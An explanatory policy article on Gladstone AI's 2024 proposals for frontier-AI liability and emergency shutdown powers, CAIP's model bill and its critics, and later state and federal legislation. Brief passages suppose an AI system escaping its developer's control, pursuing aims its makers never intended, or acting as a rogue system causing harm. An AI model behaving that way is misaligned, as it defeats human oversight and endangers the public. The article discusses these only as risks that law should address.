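# Gladstone AI's 2024 proposals on AI liability and emergency powers

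## What the 2024 plan asked Congress to enact

In February 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy that briefs American officials on artificial intelligence, gave the US State Department *Defense in Depth*, an action plan for preventing AI catastrophes (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). It recommended export controls, research funding, international law and a new federal regulator. It also recommended that Congress make developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, civilly and criminally liable for harm, and give officials emergency powers to halt a dangerous system at once. Harris, Harris and Beall worried that somebody might use an AI system as a weapon, for instance to design a biological or cyber attack, or that a developer might lose control of a system it had built.

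Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, had been briefing officials since 2021. They were repeatedly told that AI risk was serious but was another department's responsibility. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that they finally found interest at the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The brothers and their co-author Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, spent thirteen months on the report and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the frontier labs.

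CNN's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a State Department official confirmed the department had commissioned the plan. The plan's first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the US government. The department did not reply when TIME asked what the bureau had decided about monitoring AI. On 11 March, the day the plan became public, Beall, who had left Gladstone, launched a political action committee that aimed to get AI safety legislation through Congress by the end of the year.

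Harris and colleagues sorted their recommendations into five "lines of effort":

- LOE1: interim safeguards from the executive branch, covering the next one to three years.
- LOE2: training, warning indicators and contingency plans inside the government.
- LOE3: money for safety research, and technical standards.
- LOE4: legislation creating a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), with power to write rules and license developers, together with a liability regime.
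- LOE5: international law, an international agency and joint control of the AI supply chain.

Only LOE4 is addressed to Congress, and the Center for AI Policy's model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), was written to turn it into statutory text.

The authors assigned LOE4 to the long term, meaning four years or more. They thought AI was moving so fast that events could overtake an ordinary policymaking process before its results took effect, so executive action had to come first to gain time. In an interview for GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris described the approach as using existing authorities and identifying new legal regimes "when appropriate". FAISA's safety rules were also to follow from contingency planning that officials would do under LOE2. But the authors reported that the frontier labs expected human-level AI by the end of the decade or earlier, so a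 statute that took effect in 2028 might leave very little time before it arrived.

Gladstone's public executive summary and its full document differ in how firmly they ask for liability and emergency powers. The summary recommends, in a single bullet point, a criminal and civil liability regime that "could include" three things: rules on responsibility for damage, rules on culpability "across all levels of the AI supply chain", and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Gladstone adds that some of its recommendations may be flawed and that experts should vet them. The full document, which readers had to request, is much more specific. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz requested it and reviewed it section by section in *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024), published ten days after the release. The account below of sections 4.2.1 to 4.2.3 relies on that review unless another source is cited.

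### The gap in existing law

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines, and removing its safety guardrails is cheap and easy. Someone unknown to the developer, with no account or signed agreement, does this and uses the model to commit a crime. According to Zvi's summary, Gladstone claimed that existing law would provide no way to hold the developer liable.

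How far that is true depends on some basic legal categories. AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) explains that a civil suit against a private party is nearly always either a contract claim or a tort claim. Breach of contract means breaking an enforceable promise. Almost everything else, including car crashes, medical malpractice and defective products, is a tort, and the usual remedy is money.

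Most tort claims between strangers rest on negligence. Everyone has a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people or their property. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and the duty does not depend on a contract. To win, an injured person must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care and that the lapse caused the injury.

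Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it was not careless, or, in the words of a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". The injured person still has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities such as blasting, which are dangerous no matter how careful the operator is.

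Criminal liability, by contrast, requires a public prosecutor to bring the case, prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and normally show a guilty state of mind. The penalty can be prison. In American law, a felony is a serious crime, generally one punishable by more than a year in prison.

The claim that there is "no way to hold the creator liable" seems too strong. According to Lawfare, frontier developers already have considerable exposure to liability if they act negligently and their systems cause physical harm or property damage. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the tort best suited to this technology. According to an abstract of the article in The ALI Adviser, negligence is broad enough to cover several routes to serious harm, including open-source releases and poor security for model weights.

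The part of Gladstone's claim that holds up concerns proof. The victim of an openly released model would have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was careless, even though respectable companies routinely did it, and that the developer should pay for a crime somebody else chose to commit. No federal statute settled either question in 2024. Developers and their customers can divide up risk by contract, but third parties have no contract with anyone involved, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Zvi agreed that the gap was real, but only thought it mattered once models were so capable that letting malicious actors have them was irresponsible. In March 2024, Zvi did not think they were that capable.

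### Civil liability and the option to buy out of it

Section 4.2.1 would have given the creators of AI systems duties to prevent inadvertent harm, prevent the infiltration of third parties' systems, safeguard the configuration of advanced AI (including its weights), and maintain security against unauthorised use.

These provisions would write the duties of negligence law into statute, so a victim would no longer have to argue from general principles that a careful company locks up its weights. The plan also implies strict liability for some developers. It sorts models into tiers, mainly by the computing power used to train them, and the tier determines how much regulation a developer faces. Gladstone offered the computing figures purely as illustrations. A developer whose model fell below the demanding third tier could choose to enter it anyway and receive protection from strict liability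 in return. That protection would be pointless unless developers outside the tier faced strict liability for at least some harms. Zvi also reads the section as strict liability plus a ban on open weights.

The bargain is clever because the developer knows more about its model than the regulator does. A regulator who draws a line by computing power has to guess which models are dangerous, and will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lenient. A developer confident that its small model is harmless can stay in the lighter tier and accept liability if it is wrong, or choose closer supervision if it has doubts. Zvi saw this as a possible alternative to very low compute thresholds for everyone. The Institute for Law & AI supports the same mechanism more generally, because liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best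 placed to find cheap ones.

A developer with few assets has less reason to volunteer for the stricter tier. A start-up with ten million dollars in the bank faces a maximum penalty of ten million dollars, however much damage its model could do.

The effect on open models is more drastic. A company with a duty to safeguard its model weights cannot also post them on the internet. Zvi presumes that opting into the third tier would not help, because that tier would also forbid open release. The section is therefore, in Zvi's description, in effect a ban on open release, whatever the merits of the liability rule. Zvi did not reject such a ban outright, since open weights seemed fine to Zvi in the lowest tier but unacceptable in the third. The dispute is over where between those tiers to draw the line.

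A year later, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a trade that closely resembles Gladstone's option, though there is no evidence that Ball borrowed it. Developers who opt in to certification by private bodies, which the government authorises and oversees, would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse.

### Criminal liability

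Damages deter a company only if it expects to survive long enough to pay them. In section 4.2.2, Gladstone argued that the stakes were high enough to need criminal penalties for the most brazen or damaging violations. Its proposed felonies included defying an order to stop and breaching "the conditions", apparently those under which a developer was allowed to operate. According to TIME, Gladstone also wanted the government to urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time as a penalty.

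Zvi had no trouble with making it a crime for a developer to ignore a direct order to stop, which is appropriate if the danger is as grave as Gladstone believed. He objected to criminal penalties for breaching "the conditions" because the phrase sounded vague. For example, a licence might forbid training beyond a certain scale and also require a quarterly form. If breaching any condition is a felony, an executive who files the form late commits a felony, as does one who secretly trains a forbidden model. Vague drafting would be a legal risk as well as unfair, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not tell people clearly enough what they prohibit. Zvi thought the whole section was on the aggressive side and needed some cutting back and, above all, precise definitions.

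Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised a different objection to the proposal to punish open publication. He was sympathetic to the concern, but asked TIME whether the open-source community would simply move to Europe. American prosecutors have limited reach there, and Americans could still download models published there. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said Gladstone had spent a long time looking for ways around the recommendation. He defended it on the grounds that publication cannot be undone. If a model that looks safe on release turns out to be dangerous later, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage".

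That reply explains why Gladstone wanted to penalize the release itself, before any harm occurred, but it does not answer Allen's objection. If foreign developers publish equivalent models, the United States loses the benefits of open release and the law prevents little of the damage. Gladstone's answer to that problem was the international agreements in LOE5, outside LOE4.

### Emergency powers

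Section 4.2.3 covers emergencies in which court action would come too late. Harris and colleagues define these only broadly, as dangerous and fast-moving incidents that could cause irreversible harm to national security. Officials could suspend a developer's licence, order it to halt particular capabilities, or require it to take precautions. The most severe measure would be a general moratorium, which would also stop companies that had done nothing wrong. A developer could sue afterwards for its economic losses if the order proved unjustified.

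The government would therefore act before hearing objections, whereas ordinary regulation mostly gives notice and a chance to object before an order takes effect. The right to sue is meant to make officials careful without slowing them down. Congress would have to write that right into the law explicitly, because the federal government is immune from damages suits unless it has consented to them.

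Money awarded three years later would still not revive a company that ran out of cash in the second month of a suspension. The harder problem is deciding what "unjustified" means. If officials halt a system and no catastrophe follows, the order may have prevented one or been a false alarm, and a court would often be unable to tell which. The court could instead ask whether the order was reasonable on the evidence officials had at the time, but the government would pass that test much more easily, and some developers would have to bear the losses from officials' honest mistakes.

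Zvi wrote that emergency powers "should always make one nervous", and hated the framing of the plan's section on them. The measures were narrower than the label suggested, and Zvi wanted the government to be able to make a company stand down while people work out what is going on. Zvi suggested finding a slightly different way to enable that specific power.

### Why a critic accepted most of it

Zvi criticized all three proposals but agreed with Gladstone on much of the substance. They disagreed largely over how low the thresholds are and how much the rules cost. Zvi also faulted Gladstone for omitting what Zvi considers the best argument against the proposals, which is that governments are bad at regulating, that interest groups reshape every bill, and that the resulting law is never what its designers intended.

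Zvi answered that waiting has its own dangers. A catastrophe might be impossible to stop by the time anyone fully understood it. And if powerful models spread freely, a frightened government would later have to police every device able to run one, which is far more intrusive than supervising a handful of companies. This last argument is a good one to put to people who distrust the state, because the choice is then between two interventions rather than between intervention and freedom. But it only works on someone who already thinks the catastrophes are plausible. On that point, Zvi conceded that Gladstone had not presented its findings in a way that should convince an informed sceptic.

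### A theft of weights under the three proposals

In a hypothetical case where Gladstone's proposed laws are in force, a licensed developer keeps the weights of its newest model on a server with shared passwords. An intruder copies the weights in March. In June a criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital network, the systems go down, and patients die.

Emergency powers would apply first, in March, if the developer noticed the theft and FAISA heard of it. Officials could suspend the licence, order the company to secure its servers, and halt work on the next model until it had done so. If other developers had the same weakness, officials might consider a moratorium. These orders would make a second theft less likely and might give hospitals some warning, but they would not shut down the stolen copy, which now runs on somebody else's computers and which the attackers will use in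 June.

A criminal case against the developer would take months to prepare and would depend on what the company had done before the theft. If FAISA had ordered it in January to take the server offline and the managers kept it running, they would have defied an order, the sort of conduct Zvi was content to call a felony. Without such an order, prosecutors would need to rely on a breach of licence conditions. Zvi thought it obvious that a licence for a model of this kind would require a developer not to let others steal the weights. It is unclear whether a company would breach that condition whenever a thief succeeded or only when its security was poor, and this seemingly minor ambiguity would decide the case. Under the first reading, an executive could go to prison because a very good hacker stole the weights.

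The families and the hospital would sue after June and would probably wait the longest for a result. Under ordinary negligence law, they would have to prove that reasonable security would have kept the thief out, and that the developer should be liable for deaths that two sets of criminals helped cause. Section 4.2.1 would make the first requirement easier to meet by naming the protection of model weights as a duty. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but the families would still have to show that the attackers used this model.

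If the developer had volunteered for the third tier, the strict liability claim would be gone. A negligence claim would presumably remain, and the shared passwords would make it a strong one, so the protection would most benefit developers that had been careful. Either way, a plaintiff could collect only what the company owned. Compulsory insurance would help where losses exceeded that amount. Zvi noticed that Gladstone acknowledged liability might not be enough by itself but did not mention insurance.

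## The model bill of 2024 and its critics

On 11 March 2024, the day Gladstone's plan became public, a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) on its website. The RAAIA was a model bill, meaning finished statutory text that any member of Congress could introduce. CAIP wrote that the bill "corresponds to" LOE4, the part of the plan addressed to Congress. CAIP formally launched the bill on 9 April with its *Release* (2024).

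CAIP almost certainly knew what LOE4 contained before the public did, since it had a matching bill ready on the day it was released. CAIP said it was "proud to be working alongside Gladstone AI", though it did not agree with every suggestion in the plan. That is evidence of contact, but not of joint drafting. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, had joined as its legislative director and later listed writing and editing the model legislation among his duties. CAIP most likely wrote its own bill to fit a plan it had already seen.

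The bill would create an agency with almost the same name as the one Gladstone proposed, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, hold its weights and deploy it. Panels of three human "AI Judges" would decide each application, and a developer could appeal within the agency and then in court. Zvi, the blogger who had reviewed Gladstone's plan, also went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and called it forceful, flawed and thoughtful.

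### Section 14: who pays

According to Zvi, section 14 imposes a duty of care on AI developers and uses nearly every tool a legislature has to make them pay for harm. Liability is strict, with an exception for bona fide error. It is also joint and several, so an injured party can collect the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Victims can sue, as can the government on the public's behalf. Courts may also award punitive damages beyond the victim's loss.

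Suppose a frontier developer lets a five-person start-up build a plug-in on its model, and the two together cause a disaster that the start-up has no money to pay for. Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover all their losses from the developer, which then has to seek a contribution from the start-up. Without that rule, they might recover only the developer's share. Green-Lowe later said the rule was meant to keep developers from handing off responsibility to "under-capitalized business partners".

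The section also rules out two defences. A developer could not escape liability by pointing out that its model was open source, which addresses the gap Gladstone had complained of. The victim of a crime committed with a downloaded model would no longer have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was careless. A developer also could not plead that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment, meaning its pursuit of aims its makers never intended. That plea might work in an ordinary negligence case, because negligence covers only harms a reasonable person would have anticipated, and a loss of control may well surprise the developer.

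The exception for bona fide error could undo much of this. In other American statutes, such exceptions typically excuse an unintentional mistake if the defendant maintained reasonable procedures to avoid it. If section 14 works the same way, a careful developer could often escape liability, and the rule would be closer to negligence with the burden of proof reversed than to the strict liability that applies to blasting.

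Unlike in Gladstone's version, the agency could make insurance a condition of a permit, and the judges would consider a developer's plan for obtaining it when they assessed the application. Zvi approved, writing "Yes, please."

He supported civil liability in principle but thought CAIP had made the terms as strict as they could be while remaining sane. He said he was no legal expert, but suspected that the terms went too far and that a compromise would be wise. He did not say which terms to give up. Punitive damages seem the easiest to restrict, for instance to developers that knew of a danger and ignored it, because punishing a company that did nothing wrong has little point and victims would still recover their losses.

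### Section 15: who goes to prison

The bill is more precise about crimes than Gladstone's plan was. Its felonies carry ten to twenty-five years in prison, and Zvi lists five of them:

- ignoring an emergency order and failing to take the steps within one's power to comply;
- training a system after the agency has refused a permit;
- knowingly violating the conditions of a permit;
- knowingly making false statements in an application;
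- fraudulently claiming an intention to take safety precautions.

Misdemeanours carry six months to a year in prison, plus fines. They include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, recklessly failing to meet a requirement, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to reduce scrutiny.

The word "knowingly" partly fixes a problem Zvi had with the plan, where any breach of "the conditions" looked like a felony. An executive whose company lost its weights to a very good hacker would be safe, because he did not knowingly break a rule about protecting them, but one who left shared passwords in place after reading that the permit forbade them would not be. However, an executive can also knowingly file a quarterly form late, and nothing in the felony as Zvi describes it separates serious conditions from trivial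 ones, so prosecutors would have to use their own judgment about which violations to charge.

The bill also gives developers an odd incentive not to apply for a permit if they expect to be refused. Training a model after a refusal is a felony, but training the same model without ever applying is a misdemeanour. Zvi disliked this, and also thought that sabotaging a benchmark should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on the application. He guessed that the prison terms were otherwise fine, because the government would have to prove knowledge or outright defiance.

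Unlike most critics, Jules Robins, the only person who answered Zvi's public request for other readers, thought some punishments were too light for violations that could prove pivotal. Robins also thought the scheme depended on senior officials embracing its spirit.

### Section 16: who can stop everything

Under section 16, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk from AI. Only Congress could extend it. During the emergency the government could suspend permits, stop activity related to frontier AI, order safety precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. A final clause would allow any other action, consistent with the rest of the law, that the administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk".

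Gladstone's list was shorter and did not include seizing weights or limiting hardware. Some of CAIP's additions are useful. Orders to a developer cannot stop a stolen model from running on someone else's machines, but an order restricting hardware might, if the thieves were renting servers in the United States. The final clause is harder to defend because it lets the official using the power decide its limits.

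Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, called the emergency powers "dictatorial" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He reported that the administrator could close the entire frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Once the president declared an emergency, the administrator could also seize and destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from buildings, and draft in the FBI and federal marshals. Chilson also objected to criminal penalties outside the emergency powers. The bill would make it a crime to buy or even transport a single covered chip without the right form, and for an agency employee to wilfully refuse to carry out duties under it.

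CAIP replied within weeks. Green-Lowe (2024) called the article "deeply misleading" in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* and disputed it on three points.

The first disagreement was over the six-month figure. Green-Lowe wrote that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Both numbers could be right if the bill had a six-month ceiling and an earlier cut-off for orders the president had not endorsed, or if the two men were reading different drafts. The bill's sections had been rearranged at some point, since the rulemaking section refers to emergency powers "granted by Section 11", although section 11 in Zvi's numbering deals with appeals. Zvi's summary does not settle the matter because it covers only the president's own declaration, which is limited to a year.

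The correction matters less than it seems to, because even on Green-Lowe's account an unelected official could stop the industry for two months before the president had to agree, which is long enough to ruin a young company. Green-Lowe defended this as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies", which it is if the administrator is good at recognising them. His letter did not address the seizures, the guards or the marshals.

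Chilson wrote that the bill would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempted weather models. According to Zvi's summary, weather forecasting is on a list of uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, so the bill would place a light burden on weather models rather than exempt them entirely.

The third dispute concerned open-source projects, which Chilson said would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe called that false, noting that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point rebuts Chilson's claim. According to Zvi, the criteria for permits to hold model weights include knowing customers' real identities. He also could not see how an openly released high-concern model could meet the criteria for deployment, since its developer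 cannot monitor, trace or shut it down. The bill forbids automatic refusals, but Zvi thought this would only delay a refusal.

### The argument over emergency rules

Chilson had first attacked the bill on social media in April, calling it the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had seen in his career and singling out section 6, on how the agency makes rules. Zvi had relied on a summary of that section by Gemini, Google's AI model, and went back to read it after seeing Chilson's post. Section 6 contains something like a second set of emergency powers that needs no emergency declaration.

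A major new federal rule normally takes effect only after sixty days, so that Congress can review it first. Under section 6, the administrator could skip the wait by finding that delay would leave a major security risk uncontained. A developer could then be in breach of a rule issued less than a week earlier. Congress would keep its power to strike the rule down afterwards, so Chilson overstated the clause's effect when he described it in his Reason article as exempting the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, the statute that imposes the delay.

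Another clause weakens Congress's power to strike down rules. Once Congress has rejected a rule, an agency may not issue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, changing one material threshold or consequence by 20% would be enough to make the rule different. If Congress rejected a $10 million fine, for example, the agency could then issue a $12 million one. Chilson persuaded Zvi, the bill's most sympathetic reviewer, on this point. Zvi called the provision "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

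The bill would also limit judicial review. A judge could set aside a rule that tightened the definitions or scoring criteria only on clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside would pose no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded his authority. A developer would find the first very hard to prove because experts dispute the technology's risks. Zvi was unhappy with the clause but found it narrow enough to tolerate.

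### Prior restraint and the severability clause

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, and American courts accept such orders only in extreme cases. The objection holds only if the permit requirements restrict speech. It is strongest against requirements that would stop a researcher from publishing a model's weights, since American courts have treated some computer code as protected expression, and weaker against a rule about securing a data centre.

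Zvi guessed from Duffield's tone that he worked at Cato or Reason, and did not answer his legal objections. He complained instead that such critics object to every bill in the same terms, so nobody can tell which bills a court would strike down. That complaint is fair, but it leaves open whether a court would strike down this bill.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, another critic, singled out the severability clause. Most large statutes have one, which normally keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it. CAIP's clause opens with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It keeps the rest of the act in force except where that would be counterproductive for safety. It then directs courts to rewrite an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it, so that it still promotes safety as far as the Constitution allows. Mittelsteadt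 read this as almost claiming that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply.

Zvi also disliked the clause when he first read it, but he changed his mind. If a court found that the moratorium power violated due process because companies had no hearing, CAIP's clause would have the court add a hearing and keep the power, rather than strike the power down as it would under an ordinary clause. Zvi thought that all laws should work this way and that Congress could always overrule a court's change if it disliked it.

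Mittelsteadt's reading is hard to reconcile with the clause's text, which keeps the Constitution supreme. But the clause does give judges a job that belongs to legislators. Federal courts generally refuse to write new statutory terms, and Zvi conceded that the American system does not allow it by default. A court would probably ignore the instruction, and in that case CAIP would have gained nothing from the clause while giving its opponents an alarming paragraph to cite.

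### Whether there is an alternative

In discussing the emergency powers, Zvi repeatedly asked what a president should do after concluding that an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe. He did not consider waiting for Congress to pass a law a serious answer. He believed that presidents already have the power to stop such a system in practice, with elections as the check on it. He knew the standard reply, that a government allowed to break the law in emergencies will create emergencies. He hated states of emergency too, but he hated them more "when you do it anyway and call it something else".

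In 2025 Green-Lowe made a more careful case for emergency powers. He argued that some AI disasters would unfold so slowly that Congress could legislate in the ordinary way, and some so quickly that no government could react. Emergency powers are for those in between, where a rogue system or a reckless developer would take days or weeks to cause a disaster. Rules written in advance, he argued, would make a proportionate response more likely. Without them, officials might respond too weakly because they were unsure what they were allowed to do, or too strongly, for example by nationalising all advanced AI over a marginal threat.

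This is a good argument for having an emergency statute, but it also counts against parts of CAIP's first bill. A law that lets an official take any action that seems necessary does little to plan in advance. Chilson's list of powers and Green-Lowe's reasoning are compatible if the law names the permissible measures, requires the president's signature within days and drops the catch-all power.

### What happened to the bill

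No member of Congress had sponsored the RAAIA when Chilson's article appeared, though California's SB 1047, his other target, had already passed the state senate. On 8 July 2024 Green-Lowe wrote that it was crucial for Congress to pass the model bill swiftly. Sixteen days later, citing the short election-year calendar, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put forward a much smaller agenda in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024). It covered cybersecurity standards, emergency planning for AI threats and whistleblower protection, but did not include liability or any shutdown power.

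On 29 April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a rewritten model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on training. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans, since private auditors would do much of the work that the first version gave to officials. A smaller federal office would review the audits and could block a model's deployment.

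The liability rules survived in a narrower form. Green-Lowe confirmed that joint and several liability remained, as did the federal government's right to sue on the public's behalf. Private plaintiffs could now sue under the act only as a group that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The families affected by a single hospital attack would probably fall short of that and have to rely on ordinary negligence law. CAIP promised a standard of care in its announcement, but neither the announcement nor Green-Lowe's account mentions strict liability or punitive damages, the harshest terms of the 2024 version.

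The bill also kept emergency powers, with specific procedures and compensation for innocent parties. The compensation brought CAIP closer to Gladstone, whose plan had let developers sue for their losses after an unjustified order. If "innocent" means what it appears to mean, a blameless company could be compensated under the bill without proving that officials had made a mistake.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) knew the new bill was still ambitious for Congress. In *Model Legislation* (2025), it called the bill "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival, and offered to split it up for any office that wanted only one piece. Green-Lowe did not expect the bill to pass quickly. He hoped that after a frightening incident, Congress would turn to a plan it already knew. In the spring of 2023, members had been alarmed about AI, but the safety movement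 had no bill to give them.

By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its edits to their own AI bills, according to Green-Lowe, who kept their names confidential. The edits he gave as examples concerned the powers and independence of safety offices. None of the three bills passed. Kraus later announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was closing for lack of funding after two years of advocacy. In CAIP's last normal week, a colleague finished an estimate of what the model bill would cost to implement.

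Others have since proposed similar measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) addresses strict liability. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new federal officer would license and oversee outside verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). CAIP had told congressional offices that it was flexible about being credited for anything they took from its bill, so the lack of credit is weak evidence that no one borrowed from it.

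## Developer liability in later bills and laws

California's legislature passed a liability bill while the Center for AI Policy was promoting its model bill in Washington. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in early February 2024, before Gladstone delivered its plan, and both chambers had passed it by the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was milder than either Washington proposal, relying on civil suits rather than prison terms and on reasonable care rather than strict liability.

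The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", which mainly meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

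Before training, a developer had to secure the model against intruders, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol. The duty of care also covered copies held by other people, including many modified ones. A developer that carelessly published a dangerous model's weights could therefore have been liable for what others did with them. Gladstone had complained about the lack of such liability.

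Only the state attorney general could sue under the bill for harm. If a violation hurt someone or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with a $500 million disaster, but the attorney general could also seek damages and punitive damages. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, but they kept their existing rights and could probably have cited a breach of the statute as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case.

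Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention liability. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The same complaint would apply to Gladstone's tiers, which depended mainly on computing power. Newsom also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The message is still weak evidence that he would have signed a liability bill with a better threshold, because a public justification can leave out a governor's other reasons.

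### What the states enacted instead

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dropped the earlier bill's duty of care but kept documentation and reporting requirements. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

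New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to narrow it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference.

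| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Maximum civil penalty | Enforced by | New right to sue for injured people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Attorney general | No |
| SB 53 (California) | In effect since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
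| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |

The three enacted laws penalize developers for failing to publish or report, for making misleading statements and for breaking their own frameworks, but not for causing harm. If a model helped to kill a hundred people, its developer would owe California nothing under SB 53 as long as it had published a framework, followed it and reported the deaths on time. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a framework that commits them to little is harder to breach.

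The penalties are also small. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. New York's original penalties were $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments cut them by 90%.

New York and Illinois explicitly rule out a private right of action. Illinois legislators added that language by amendment, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also preserves a developer's ability to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. SB 53 does let whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but that provision doesn't help accident victims.

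However, all three laws leave existing rights intact and may make them more useful. In a negligence suit, a published framework shows what the company thought was necessary, and the company would find it hard to explain to a jury any evidence that it ignored its own rules.

The three states' laws would do little about the stolen weights and the hospital attack described earlier. Under SB 1047, the theft itself would have been a safety incident, which the developer would have had to report within 72 hours, in March. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury, so a report might not be due until June, after the patients had died. Any penalty would go to the state, and the families would still have to bring an ordinary negligence suit.

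The origins of these laws are fairly clear, and Gladstone has no documented role in them. SB 53's findings credit the Joint California Policy Working Group, New York rewrote its act to match California's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two. The findings in SB 1047 and SB 53 do not mention Gladstone's plan, so unless a sponsor has cited it, the only connection is that the proposals are similar.

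### Proposals in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let injured people sue developers under federal law. The states had not given them a similar claim. The bill treats AI systems as products. Private parties, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the grounds as careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and selling a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

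The last of these is the closest to strict liability, because the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness. They would still have to prove a defect, which is difficult when a model did exactly what a criminal asked.

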